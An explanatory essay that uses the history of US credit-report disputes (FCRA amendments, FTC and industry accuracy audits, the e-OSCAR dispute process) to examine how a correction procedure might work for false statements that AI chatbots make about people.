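# Correcting what AI systems say about people: what credit report disputes teach

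## How credit reports and AI systems each produce statements about a person

A credit report is a record of how one person has borrowed and repaid money. In the United States, the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on almost every adult and sell reports from them to banks, landlords, insurers and employers. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 lets people see what a bureau holds on them and dispute what they think is wrong, which the bureau must then check.

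AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also make statements about people. Anyone can type in the name of a job applicant or a new neighbour and get a short biography, and sometimes part of it is false. US law gives the person described no procedure comparable to a credit dispute. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a general right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, called rectification, and some have begun to invoke it against AI companies. Credit disputes have a history of more than fifty years, documented in many audits, lawsuits and complaints, so they are a natural place to look for what a correction procedure for AI would need. But credit reporting and AI systems produce statements in very different ways, and the comparison depends on the details.

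### One late payment

Suppose a borrower named Nora Ellwick forgets a credit card payment due on 3 May. By early June she is more than thirty days behind. Her card company is a furnisher, the industry's word for a lender, debt collector or other firm that supplies information about people to a credit bureau. Once a month it sends the bureaus an electronic file covering its accounts, usually in a standard format called Metro 2. Each entry gives the balance, the credit available, whether a payment arrived, and a status such as "current". In the June file, Nora's status is "30 or more days late".

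The card company did not have to send it. Furnishing is voluntary, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2020), the US agency that supervises the credit bureaus and forwards complaints to them. Most of the largest furnishers report nearly everything anyway. CFPB (2012) counted about 10,000 furnishers updating more than 1.3 billion accounts a month, and each national bureau kept files on over 200 million adults. It also found that the ten largest furnishers supplied 57% of the accounts and the hundred largest supplied 76%.

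When the June batch arrives, each bureau has to work out whose file the entry belongs in. Its software compares the name, address, date of birth, Social Security number and similar details on the entry with those in its files. People share names and move house, and clerks mistype numbers, so the software has to allow some mismatch. Sometimes it allows too much, and one person's debt lands in another person's file, creating a mixed file.

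In October Nora applies for a car loan. The lender buys her credit report, which the bureau assembles at that moment from whatever her file contains. It usually also buys a credit score, a number that a formula computes from the file. Lenders use both to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2024). A recent late payment lowers the score, and the lender may turn Nora down or charge her a higher rate. The lender is the bureau's customer in this sale, and Nora is only the subject of the report.

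### What the FCRA requires

Before 1970, Nora would have had no federal right to see the file. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a history by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes people's complaints from the 1960s. Bureaus confused them with other people, or recorded that a creditor had sued them but left out how the case ended. Investigators collected neighbours' gossip about drinking habits and unmarried couples, and some fabricated negative information. Congress passed the FCRA in response. The two amendments that matter most for disputes came in 1996 and 2003.

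The 1970 law already had most of the structure. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires a bureau preparing a report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", wording that Congress has not changed since 1970. Because this duty concerns procedures, a bureau that follows reasonable ones can still issue a false report without breaching it. Maneesha Mithal of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the FCRA alongside the CFPB, told senators in 2013 that bureaus cannot guarantee 100 percent accuracy. The 1970 law also made bureaus disclose their sources, but only the "nature and substance" of the information they held, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

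Two more duties from 1970 apply when a report can harm someone. The U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* covers companies that report convictions, lawsuits and similar records to employers. When such a company reports a record, it must either tell the person that it is doing so, and to whom, or keep strict procedures to ensure that the record is complete and up to date. A lender, insurer or employer that refuses someone because of a report must tell them so and name the bureau. Most people in Nora's position would learn from that notice which company to write to. Since 1996, the notice has also had to mention the right to a free copy of the report and the right to dispute it.

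The dispute procedure itself was fairly loose at first. The 1970 text, which the U.S. Code preserves in its notes, told a bureau to reinvestigate a disputed item "within a reasonable period of time" and to delete it promptly if it turned out to be inaccurate or if nobody could verify it any longer. The second half of that rule is easy to overlook. An item that no one can confirm has to go, even if it happens to be true. If the reinvestigation settles nothing, the person may add a short statement to the file, which the bureau may limit to a hundred words, and later reports containing the item must include the statement or a summary of it. After a deletion the person can also ask the bureau to notify recent recipients of the report, going back two years for employers and six months for everyone else. (The same law bars most defamation suits over the reported information.)

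In 1996 Congress set deadlines for handling disputes. A bureau now has 30 days to investigate, and must pass the dispute to the furnisher along with all the relevant information the person sent. It may drop a dispute as frivolous, for instance because the person supplied too little to investigate, but it must give its reasons. People also gained the right to see all the information in their file except scores. A bureau can restore a deleted item only after the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must also tell the person, but may do so after restoring the item.

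The other large change in 1996 extended the FCRA's accuracy duties to furnishers. Until then, those duties had fallen on the bureaus, although the information usually came from a lender. The new section forbids furnishers to report information they know is wrong and requires them to correct their own errors. When a bureau forwards a dispute, the furnisher must investigate it within the bureau's deadline and report the result. If the item was wrong, the furnisher must also tell the other national bureaus to which it sent the item. Individuals can sue a furnisher for neglecting that investigation, but only federal and state officials can pursue it for reporting the false item in the first place.

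The 2003 amendments mostly made it easier to discover an error and dispute it. They gave everyone a free report each year from each national bureau, as the U.S. Code sets out. They required a bureau's reinvestigation to be "reasonable" and to aim at finding out whether the disputed item is inaccurate. They also made furnishers investigate some disputes that people send them directly, and left regulators to decide which ones. Finally, they required lenders to tell customers in writing about negative reporting to the national bureaus. Nora's card company could have done this with a line on her monthly bill, and one such notice covers every later negative report on the same account.

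The deadlines now look like this:

| Step | Who must act | Deadline | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer about negative reporting | Lender | Before it, or within 30 days after | 2003 |
| Ask for a free report after a refusal | The person | 60 days from the refusal notice | 1996 (30 days in the 1970 law) |
| Forward a dispute to the furnisher | Bureau | 5 business days | 1996 |
| Finish the reinvestigation | Bureau and furnisher | 30 days, or up to 45 if the person sends further relevant information | 1996 |
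| Finish a reinvestigation that follows the free yearly report | Bureau and furnisher | 45 days | 2003 |
| Send the person the result | Bureau | 5 business days after finishing | 1996 |
| Tell the person that a deleted item has returned | Bureau | 5 business days after its return | 1996 |

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a vast quantity of web pages, books, news and other writing. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that its predictions fit the text better. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers so that it responds to questions. After that, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again or releases a new one. The weights are not a collection of the training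 documents, although a model can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in training.

The model builds an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it uses the weights, the question and the answer so far to compute a score $z_i$ for every token it could produce next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

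$T$ is a setting called temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation.

Suppose someone asks a model who Nora Ellwick is, and its answer so far is "Nora Ellwick is an accountant known for her". For simplicity, assume only two tokens are likely to come next, "work", with a score of 2, and "conviction", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. At 0.5, they are 98% and 2%. If the model picks "conviction", it computes the rest of the answer from text that includes that word, and likely continuations now include "for fraud", a year and the name of a court. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, where they may catch and correct a mistake, but they generate that reasoning in the same way, token by token.

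This is why the same question can get different answers on different runs. The answer also depends on the wording of the question and anything earlier in the conversation. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, small rounding differences between runs on a busy server can change which token it picks when two are almost equally probable. So for a given claim about Nora, the useful measure is a false-statement rate, the share of answers containing the claim over a stated set of questions and repeated runs. If the rate is 5%, a person who asks once probably won't see the claim, but someone who asks twenty times has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of seeing it at least once.

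Most chatbots add other software around the model. With retrieval, the system looks up documents when a question comes in, often through a web search, and adds passages from them to the model's input. This can supply facts newer than the training data without changing the weights. The model still composes the answer token by token, so it can misread a passage or merge details from two passages. An output filter blocks or changes the model's answer, for example whenever a certain name appears. A filter that blocks "Nora Ellwick" would also block true statements about her and statements about anyone else with that name, and it might miss "N. Ellwick".

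Lawyers and data managers have mostly dealt with stored records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes "collected", "retrieved" and "generated" information because each raises different questions about provenance and accuracy. A chatbot's answer about Nora may mix all three.

### A fraud conviction that never happened

Now suppose the claim is that Nora was convicted of fraud, and it is false. A criminal record would typically reach an employer or landlord through a background screening company, which compiles court, employment and similar records on applicants. The FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Efforts to Promote Consumer Report Accuracy and Disputes* (2020) confirms that the FCRA's accuracy and dispute duties apply to these companies as well as credit bureaus. The false claim could arise in four ways, all of which can occur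 in either a screening report or a chatbot's answer.

Screening companies and AI systems can both repeat errors from their sources. If a court clerk enters a guilty verdict under the wrong case number, a screening company may accurately copy the false record. If a local news site misreports the trial, an AI system may repeat the error because the article was in its training data or because a search finds it years later.

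**An outdated source.** In this case, a court did convict Nora, but an appeal court later threw out the conviction. The original record was correct at the time. Screening companies have kept such records in circulation. The FTC charged one of them, HireRight, with failing to take reasonable steps to keep expunged convictions out of its reports, as Mithal testified, and the company paid a $2.6 million penalty. A model's weights reflect the training data as it was when the developer collected it. Retrieval can help, but only if the search finds news of the appeal, which often gets less coverage than the verdict.

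**Confusion with a namesake.** Another Nora Ellwick, in another state, did commit fraud. The FTC reported a $3 million settlement with RealPage, a tenant-screening company, over allegations that it had matched some applicants to other people's criminal records. A screening company can compare dates of birth if it has them. A language model starts with the details in the question, such as a town or profession, and the name, which is the same string of tokens for both women. A web search for the name may return pages about both, and the model may describe them as one person.

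**An AI system can invent a claim without any source.** It may say that Nora Ellwick has a conviction even though no document connects her to one. She may be a forensic accountant whom newspapers quoted in their coverage of fraud trials, so that her name occurs mostly near words like "fraud", "court" and "sentenced". With little other information about her, the model can produce a false statement when it samples words that are likely to appear near her name. The closest match in credit reporting is probably the investigator of the 1960s who made things up, though that was a person who wrote the invented claims into a file.

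The screening company's claim that Nora was convicted is a specific entry in its file on her. The copy of the FCRA on the Access Reports website defines a "file" as all the information on a person "recorded and retained" by such a company, however it stores it. The same false conviction may also appear in the court's records and in the employer's copy of the report. The court can correct its record. The screening company can correct or delete its entry, and once Nora disputes it, the company must do so by the deadline unless it can verify the conviction. The employer can change its mind about hiring her but can't change the file. If other screening companies bought the same court data, they have their own entries, and Nora would have to dispute each one.

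Where a chatbot's false claim is stored depends on where the chatbot got it. If it retrieved a false article, the claim is on the publisher's website and perhaps also in the search engine's copy. The publisher can correct the page, the search engine can drop it, and the AI company can exclude it from its searches. But none of these steps changes the model's weights, which may also encode the claim if the article was in the training data.

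If the claim comes from the weights, there is no entry to delete, because the tendency to produce it is spread across many numbers that also serve other purposes. An invented claim also has no training document to trace it to. The developer can train a new model, try to change the existing one through model editing or unlearning, or leave the model as it is and filter its output. A company that has built a product on the developer's model can usually add a filter or a corrected document for the model to retrieve, but may have no access to the weights. If a model's weights are public, anyone with a copy can alter that copy, but the original developer cannot change the copies already running on other people's machines.

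## Audits of how many credit reports contain errors

The value of a right to dispute errors depends partly on how common they are. Estimates of the share of US credit reports with errors have ranged from less than 1% to 79%, mostly because researchers used different methods. Some counted any inaccuracy, while others counted only mistakes that had led a lender to refuse someone a loan.

### The early surveys

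In 2004 the consumer group U.S. PIRG published a survey in which people checked their own credit reports and found mistakes in 79% of them. About a quarter of the reports had errors that might have affected the person's chance of getting credit, according to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), which reviews the early work. Consumers Union ran a smaller survey in 2000, with its own staff as the reviewers.

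The credit bureaus' trade association, now called the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), reported much lower error rates. In 1992 it commissioned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to study people whom lenders had refused credit. Of these people, 8% asked for a copy of their report, and lenders reversed the refusal for 3% of those who did. Multiplying the two gives 0.24%, the study's estimate of how many refusals resulted from an error. The calculation treats the reports of the 92% who didn't ask for a copy as correct. In 2003 CDIA testified to Congress that people disputed about four million items a year and that between 10.5% and 54% of those disputes concerned real errors. Dividing the number of real errors by the 16 million reports that bureaus sent to people each year gives a rate of roughly 2.5% to 13.5%.

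In 2002, the Consumer Federation of America and the National Credit Reporting Association compared the scores that the three bureaus supplied for the same mortgage applicants. Across more than 500,000 files, an applicant's highest and lowest scores differed by at least 50 points in 29% of cases and by at least 100 points in 4%.

In July 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, discounted all of this evidence. It considered the consumer surveys of limited value because their samples were not representative and they counted every inaccuracy, whether or not it could cause harm. It also doubted the industry's dispute figures, since people who were just refused credit may not resemble everyone else, and some of them will overlook an error or not dispute it. A gap between two scores doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong, because reporting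 accounts to the bureaus is voluntary and one bureau may hold accounts that another lacks.

PIRG's 79% figure came out the year after the GAO's critique but has the weaknesses the GAO described. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy*, raise another: people who found a mistake may have been more likely to send in their answers than people who found none.

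Economists at the Federal Reserve avoided the recruitment problem by examining the files that one bureau held on 248,000 randomly chosen people in 1999. Lenders had left out the credit limit on about a third of open credit cards and similar accounts. Scoring formulas often substitute the highest past balance for a missing limit, which makes a borrower look closer to the limit than they are. When the economists repeated the exercise with data from 2003, the share had fallen to 14%, and filling in the missing limits barely changed most scores. But they did not ask the people in the files anything, so they could not tell whether an account belonged to someone else.

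### The FTC's 2012 study

When Congress amended the FCRA in 2003, it also ordered the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports over eleven years. The FTC began with two small pilots, which revealed problems that any such audit has to solve. In the first, 7 of 30 participants said they would dispute an error, but only 2 did. In the second, described in the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2008), the researchers wrote the dispute letters and enclosed stamped envelopes, and at least 12 of the 15 people with a potentially serious error filed disputes.

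The second pilot also overrepresented people with high credit scores. Of 4,232 people invited, 128 took part, and 64% of them had scores of 750 or more, compared with 41% nationally. This would bias any estimate of the error rate downwards, since half of the ten participants with scores under 610 alleged a serious error and none of the 44 with scores of 790 or more did.

For the main study, the FTC took a random sample of about 175,000 people from the bureaus' databases and divided it into 25 bands by credit score. It mailed invitations in ten waves, sending more to the bands that were short of volunteers. It offered $75 to people with below-average scores and $25 to everyone else. Some 28,500 invitations produced 1,001 usable participants, or about 3.9% of the people the letters reached.

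Each participant went through their reports from the three bureaus by telephone with a trained researcher, who could clear up simple confusions, such as an unfamiliar company name on a familiar debt. Participants reviewed 2,968 reports in all. The study counted an alleged error as "potentially material" only if it concerned something that credit scores depend on, such as a late payment, a balance or a debt in collection, so a misspelt address did not count. The researchers then prepared dispute letters for the participants to sign and post. After at least eight weeks, longer than the law gives bureaus to respond, the researchers obtained new reports.

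Credit scores can change for many reasons in eight weeks, so analysts at FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, isolated the effect of the errors by working from a "frozen" copy of each original report. They first recalculated the score as if all the person's allegations were true. If the bureau then accepted only some of them, the analysts recalculated the score with just those changes.

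The FTC found that 262 people in its study (26%) had a potentially material error to dispute. At least one bureau changed a report for 206 of them (21% of everyone in the study), and the change altered a credit score for 129 (13%). Half of the score increases were under 15 points on a scale that runs from 300 to 850, but 27 people gained more than 50 points on at least one report.

A difference of a few points can change a borrower's interest rate substantially if it crosses a lender's threshold. In May 2012, FICO put the rate on a five-year car loan as low as 3.7% for people with scores of 720 or more, and as high as 17.3% for people with scores between 500 and 589. Using FICO's car-loan thresholds, the FTC found that 52 people in its sample, or 5.2%, moved into a better tier on at least one report. *Errors and Gotchas* (Consumer Reports, 2014) gives a figure of 10 million people, which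 is about what the FTC's rate would imply if the sample represented all of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files.

### Rates per person and per report

Journalists and lobbyists quoted these results very differently. The FTC announced that 5% of consumers had an error that could make them pay more for loans or insurance. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a handout in the Utah Legislature's files, presented the same study under the figure "97.8%". Both figures are correct, but the handout's is the share of reports, rather than consumers, without such an error.

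Turner and colleagues give a simple example. Ten people each check three reports, and two of them find an error in one report. The error rate is 2 in 10 people, or 20%, but 2 in 30 reports, or 6.7%. More generally, if each person has $n$ reports and each affected person has errors in $k$ of them on average, then

$$\text{rate per person} = \text{rate per report} \times \frac{n}{k}$$

In the FTC's data $n$ is just under 3, and $k$ varies with the kind of error:

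| Outcome | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) | Affected reports per affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially material error | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) | 2.2 |
| A bureau changed a report | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) | 1.9 |
| A score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) | 1.6 |
| Moved to a better car-loan tier | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) | 1.3 |

Mistakes that people disputed often appeared at two or three bureaus, so the rates per person and per report in the first row are fairly close. A correction that moved someone into a better tier usually did so at only one bureau, so the rate per person in the last row is more than twice the rate per report.

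The FTC prefers the rate per person because lenders often combine a person's three reports and scores. That is reasonable, but combining them can also dilute an error's effect. Turner and colleagues point out that 4.1% of the FTC's participants had at least one score change by 30 points or more, but the average of the three scores moved that far for only 1.6%. How much an error harms someone depends on which reports the lender buys.

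The share of people with at least one error also rises with the amount of data collected, even if furnishers are no less careful. If ten furnishers each have a mistake in 1% of their customers' records, a person with an account at all ten has a $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, chance of at least one error. Someone measuring a chatbot's errors must also choose whether to count answers or people, because the share of answers that are false can differ greatly from the share of people who are the subject of at least one false answer.

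### The industry's study

The main competing study came out in May 2011, a year before the FTC's. The Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a private research group, conducted it. CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, funded the work and has since described it as "independent".

PERC used the same basic method as the FTC's pilots. People checked their credit reports and disputed what looked wrong, and PERC measured how their scores changed. It recruited 2,338 people from a market research firm's panel, 4.1% of those it contacted. They examined 3,876 reports, and most people looked at only one. They worked alone with a written guide and filed their own disputes. PERC (2013) defended this as a way to make disputing easier without distorting the sample, and argued that nobody yet knew whether coaching would give different results.

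In PERC's study, only 3.1% of reports rose in score after a dispute, against 6.6% in the FTC's, and about 0.5% moved to a better tier, against 2.2%. The FTC offered two explanations for PERC's lower figures. First, PERC matched its sample to the census but not to the distribution of credit scores, so it included too many people with high scores. Second, only about two-thirds of the PERC participants who found possible errors confirmed that they had disputed them, while 91% of the FTC's participants mailed their ready-made letters.

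PERC's 2011 study had already discussed how its results would look if people who had not disputed had had the same outcomes as those who had. Turner and colleagues, who work at PERC, set figures adjusted in this way beside the FTC's in 2013:

| Share of reports examined | PERC | PERC, adjusted for missing disputes | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rose | 3.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Score rose by 25 points or more | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
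| Moved to a better tier | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

The adjustment probably goes too far. When PERC asked people why they did not plan to dispute, 61% said the error was too minor or they weren't sure it was an error. Their disputes would presumably have changed fewer scores. The tiers are not quite comparable either, because PERC used VantageScore, a different scoring formula. Still, the gap between the industry's study and the government's seems to come more from who took part and how much help they had than from who funded them. For designing a dispute procedure, the most relevant result is the third of PERC's participants who saw a possible error but did not confirm a dispute, even with a guide and repeated reminders.

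### Whether a changed report was wrong

Both studies relied on the dispute process to decide what was an error. Mithal told senators in 2013 that the FTC treated an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the report after a dispute. But a bureau must also delete or change an item when the furnisher fails to answer in time. Turner and colleagues add that some furnishers change whatever a customer disputes, regardless of what their own records show. So some of the items the FTC counted as confirmed errors may have been accurate, and neither study could measure how many.

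The count of confirmed errors leaves out errors that the bureaus wrongly refused to correct. The bureaus refused every change requested by 56 of the 262 people who asked for changes, and left at least one disputed item in place for another 109. A furnisher that checks a dispute against its own faulty record will report that the wrong information is correct. If all 56 people were right about at least one item, the share of people with an error would be 26%, not the confirmed 21%. The FTC also calculated that if every allegation had been true, scores would have risen for 11.6% of reports, compared with the 6.6% for which they did rise.

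The FTC's own data contain evidence that the dispute process was unreliable. Participants disputed 177 items with all three bureaus at once. All three sided with the person on 31% of these items, all three rejected the dispute on 38%, and the bureaus acted differently on the remaining 31%. Some of those differences may be harmless, as when one bureau corrects an account and another deletes it. But sometimes one bureau removed an account and another left it unchanged, so at least one of them was wrong about whether it belonged there.

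The FTC knew about this weakness from the start, writing in its 2008 report that it could find no affordable way to independently establish whether a disputed item was true. For its final report, in 2015, its contractor interviewed 121 of the 179 people who still had an unresolved dispute. The FTC reported that 37 of them now accepted that the original information was correct, while 84 still believed that at least one item was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up, and 38 planned to continue. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy* (2015) lists the main reasons for giving up as the error not seeming important enough (40%) and a lack of time (23%).

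Rhode's *FTC Reviews Credit Report Dispute Process and Reaches Conclusion*, a post on a debt advice website, summarises the interviews. In 24% of the disputes over accounts that people had said were not theirs, they recognised on reflection that the accounts might be theirs. Some had co-signed a loan or were authorised users of someone else's card. The summary suggests lowering the study's count of such accounts by about a quarter, but not its figures for score changes, which came only from changes the bureaus had made.

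People are sometimes wrong about their own files, so a procedure that accepted every dispute would delete a fair number of true statements. But 84 of the 121 people still disagreed, which is a lot given that a trained researcher had already helped them. The corrections the bureaus made mostly lasted. When the FTC obtained new reports for 202 people a year later, a deleted item had returned for only two of them.

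The low response rate is harder to assess. With 1,001 people, the 21% figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but the larger worry is that the 4% who accepted the invitation differ from the 96% who did not. People who suspect a mistake have more reason to spend an hour on the telephone about it. In the FTC's basic credit data, the two groups were similar in most respects, including late payments and debts in collection. But participants had more than twice as many accounts under dispute (0.15 per person, against 0.065), and a quarter had disputed something before. This could bias the estimate in either direction, since people who have complained before may have had more errors to begin with or may already have removed them. Participants were also much better educated than the country as a whole, which probably made the estimate too low, because less educated participants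 had more errors.

People mostly disputed items that hurt them, so the study provides little evidence about errors that raise a score. It did not cover accounts missing from a report, and it could not detect errors that participants failed to notice.

### How one person's debt lands in another's file

Some of the most damaging errors are debts that belong to someone else. In the FTC study, people disputed 413 of the 502 contested collection entries, and 246 of the 708 contested loan and card accounts, because they said the debts were not theirs. The bureaus corrected about half of each. Some of these disputes probably arose from identity theft and others from mixed files. Follow-up interviews showed that some arose because people had forgotten the debts.

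Credit bureaus can't rely on Social Security numbers alone to match records, because many records arrive without one, the FTC explains, and others have a wrong digit. If a bureau insisted on a perfect match, it would scatter one person's accounts over several files, so it accepts a different number if the other details are close enough. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reported in 2009 on mixed files that arose because a bureau's software required only seven of the number's nine digits to match.

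Suppose that any seven digits will do, as long as they are in the right positions. Then each number has 2,997 near-matches among the billion possible ones:

$$\binom{9}{1}\times 9 + \binom{9}{2}\times 9^2 = 81 + 2{,}916 = 2{,}997$$

If the Social Security numbers of 200 million people with credit files were spread evenly over that range, about 600 would nearly match Nora Ellwick's, and almost none of those people would share her name. But the numbers are not spread evenly, because until 2011 the first digits depended on where a person applied, and siblings whose parents applied for them together could receive nearly identical numbers. A sister named Norma at the same address might therefore pass every test for a match.

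Looser matching produces more mixed files but fewer fragments, so a bureau has to balance the two. Its customers' interests push it towards looser matching. As the FTC notes, a lender loses more when a borrower defaults than when it turns away a good one. A lender would therefore usually rather see a bad debt that might be Nora's than miss one that is, while Nora would prefer the opposite.

No audit has produced a rate for mixed files. The 2002 study of mortgage applicants comes closest. In about 10% of the 1,500 cases that its researchers examined in detail, a bureau had returned an extra report. The extra report was about the wrong person, reflected a variation in the applicant's name, or combined the applicant's accounts with someone else's. The FTC's study checked whether people's own reports contained other people's debts, but it was not designed to find out whether a lender who asked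 about Nora would receive a report on somebody else.

### What nobody has measured since 2012

The FTC's 2015 follow-up was the last report Congress had asked for, and no one has repeated the 2012 study with a representative sample. Later figures come from volunteers. In 2021 Consumer Reports asked its supporters and others to check their credit reports, and 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers found at least one error. Most of the errors concerned personal details such as names and addresses. 11% of the volunteers found an error in account information. In 2024 Consumer Reports ran a similar exercise with the advocacy group WorkMoney. Of those who checked their reports, 44% found an error and 27% found one they considered serious.

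These numbers do not show a rise from the FTC's 21%, because Consumer Reports counted errors that could not affect a score and did not use the dispute process to test what volunteers reported. Its volunteers were also self-selected, and it did not try to match the national distribution of credit scores. The two exercises suggest that errors remained easy to find, but they are weak evidence of a change even between 2021 and 2024, because the people and the questions differed.

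We therefore do not know whether credit reports have become more or less accurate since 2012. Turner and colleagues called for repeated studies using the same method. They also proposed inserting known errors into people's reports to see how many those people catch. Without an experiment like this, every estimate depends on which errors people happen to notice. No one has also checked a sample of disputes against original documents, such as bank statements and court records, to find out how often the person was right and the furnisher wrong.

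The FTC's study also covered only credit reports from the three national bureaus. It left out the reports that screening companies sell to employers and landlords, where a false fraud conviction would be most likely to appear.

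## How credit bureaus investigate disputes

The dispute process the audits relied on runs mostly through a computer network called e-OSCAR (Online Solution for Complete and Accurate Reporting). Equifax, Experian, TransUnion and a smaller bureau, Innovis, built and own the network, which connected them to 16,000 furnishers by 2011.

Suppose Nora Ellwick finds an unpaid $1,840 debt to a furniture shop on her credit report. The debt is her sister Norma's, and a debt collector now reports it. Nora sends the bureau a two-page letter explaining the mix-up and a copy of the shop's contract, which has Norma's signature and date of birth.

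### From a letter to a code

The CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) describes how the bureaus said they handled a letter like this. A clerk finds Nora's file, picks out the disputed account and chooses one or two codes from a list of 29, which includes "Not his/hers", "Claims account closed" and "Belongs to another individual with same/similar name". People who dispute online choose the code themselves. In 2011, 44% of disputes came by post, 42% online and 13% by telephone.

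In 2011 the bureaus settled or rejected about 15% of disputes internally. For example, a bureau may simply accept someone's correction to a misspelt address, or refuse to look again at an old dispute that someone repeats without new information. The CFPB didn't know how many of these decisions favoured the person who raised the dispute.

A bureau may also decide that the letter is not really from Nora. Credit repair companies charge people to dispute negative items on their reports, and they send disputes in bulk, including some against accurate items. The bureaus try to screen out disputes from these companies. Representative Clyburn (2022), who chaired a House subcommittee that obtained the bureaus' data, wrote that people were sending the bureaus at least twice as many disputes as the CFPB had estimated. According to ACA International, a trade group for debt collectors, the subcommittee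 also found that the bureaus had thrown out at least 13.8 million disputes without investigating them between 2019 and 2021.

The screening rejects some genuine letters. ProPublica (2026) describes the case of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. After two disputes and a complaint to the CFPB failed, she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager saying she was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the dispute came from her.

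If Nora's letter gets through, the bureau sends the debt collector an electronic form called an Automated Consumer Dispute Verification, or ACDV. It contains the identifying details in her file, the code, and space for up to 255 characters of explanation. In 2011 the bureaus used that space in only 26% of forms. The bureau would reduce Nora's two pages to a code and possibly a sentence. Before about 2013, the contract with Norma's signature would have stayed at the bureau because e-OSCAR could not carry documents.

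Wu (2010), in *Automated Injustice*, the journal version of the National Consumer Law Center's 2009 report, found that the bureaus had cut the number of codes from about 100 under an earlier system to 26. Five of them covered 84% of disputes:

| Code | Share of disputes |
|---|---|
| Not his/hers | 30.5% |
| Disputes account status or payment history | 21.2% |
| Claims inaccurate information, did not provide specific dispute | 16.8% |
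| Disputes amounts | 8.8% |
| Claims account closed by consumer | 7.0% |

About one dispute in six therefore reached the furnisher with no indication of what was supposed to be wrong. Some consumers' letters are that vague, but Rosemary Krajewski's was specific. She had co-signed a car loan for her ex-husband, and the lender repossessed the car after police arrested their adult son in it and towed it away. Nobody had missed a payment, and she explained this to TransUnion. TransUnion sent the lender a form stating that she claimed the company would change the item, and asked the lender to verify all account information. The lender compared the form with its records and confirmed the repossession.

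Wu also quotes sworn testimony from the bureaus' staff. A TransUnion employee said in 2006 that her part in a dispute ended once she had chosen the code, and that she did not judge whether the person owed the money. In 2007 an Equifax vice-president said that a contractor's staff in the Philippines read the letters and sent disputes on to furnishers, but did not phone or email the person, the lender or anyone else outside the two companies. Wu is an advocate and chose these extracts from lawsuits against the bureaus, so they may leave out better practice elsewhere. But the witnesses were describing their companies' standard procedures, and the bureaus gave the CFPB much the same account a few years later.

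### What the furnisher checks

At the debt collector, an employee opens the electronic record of the account and chooses one of four replies: the account is accurate, it needs a change, it should come off the report, or it should come off because of fraud. Suppose the collector's record lists "N. Ellwick" at the address where both sisters once lived. The surname, initial and address match those on the form, so the employee marks the debt as accurate. She probably has no contract to check, because companies that buy old debts often receive little more than a spreadsheet of names and balances.

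Even a more careful employee might confirm the debt, because it is real and the collector's record of it may be entirely correct. The bureau made the mistake when it put the debt in Nora's file. The CFPB noted that furnishers are very likely to confirm debts that a bureau has attached to the wrong person. For mixed files, then, the standard procedure sends the dispute to a company that may have no record of the error.

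In other disputes the furnisher's own record is wrong. Charles King's ex-girlfriend had opened a credit card in his name, and a debt buyer called Asset Acceptance later bought the unpaid balance. When King disputed it, Asset Acceptance compared the bureau's data with its own file, which was the source of that data. It never asked the original bank for the card application, which might have shown that the signature was not King's.

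Some furnishers didn't even search the records they had. Danny and Gay Robertson paid off a $222.22 balance with GE Money Bank by telephone, and GE gave them a confirmation number. GE's internal records showed the payment, but nobody had credited it to the account. When TransUnion forwarded the couple's dispute, GE confirmed the bad debt the same day.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, urged regulators in 2006 to define reporting as accurate if it reflects the furnisher's records. Under that definition, GE's answer might have counted as accurate, because the account itself still showed the debt.

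Around 2013, after the CFPB had drawn attention to the missing documents, the bureaus began uploading people's letters and evidence to e-OSCAR. Furnishers could now see what Nora had sent, but they did not always look. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019) quotes a 2015 deposition from a worker at Chrysler Financial. The company had sued a man named Gary Sullivan over a debt and lost, but kept reporting the debt through 21 disputes. The worker testified that she was trained to check disputes without reading the notes on the account. The form she had answered came with an attached image, but she did not remember what it was or know whether there was a way to look at it.

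### What the bureau does with the reply

The bureau usually enters the furnisher's reply in the file as it arrives and sends the person a letter with the result. The industry's figures for three periods, which the CFPB collected, show how disputes ended:

| Result | 2002 | 2004 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnisher changed the item | 27% | 54% | 61% |
| Furnisher confirmed the item | 46% | 22% | 22% |
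| Furnisher asked for deletion | 10.5% | 18% | 13.5% |
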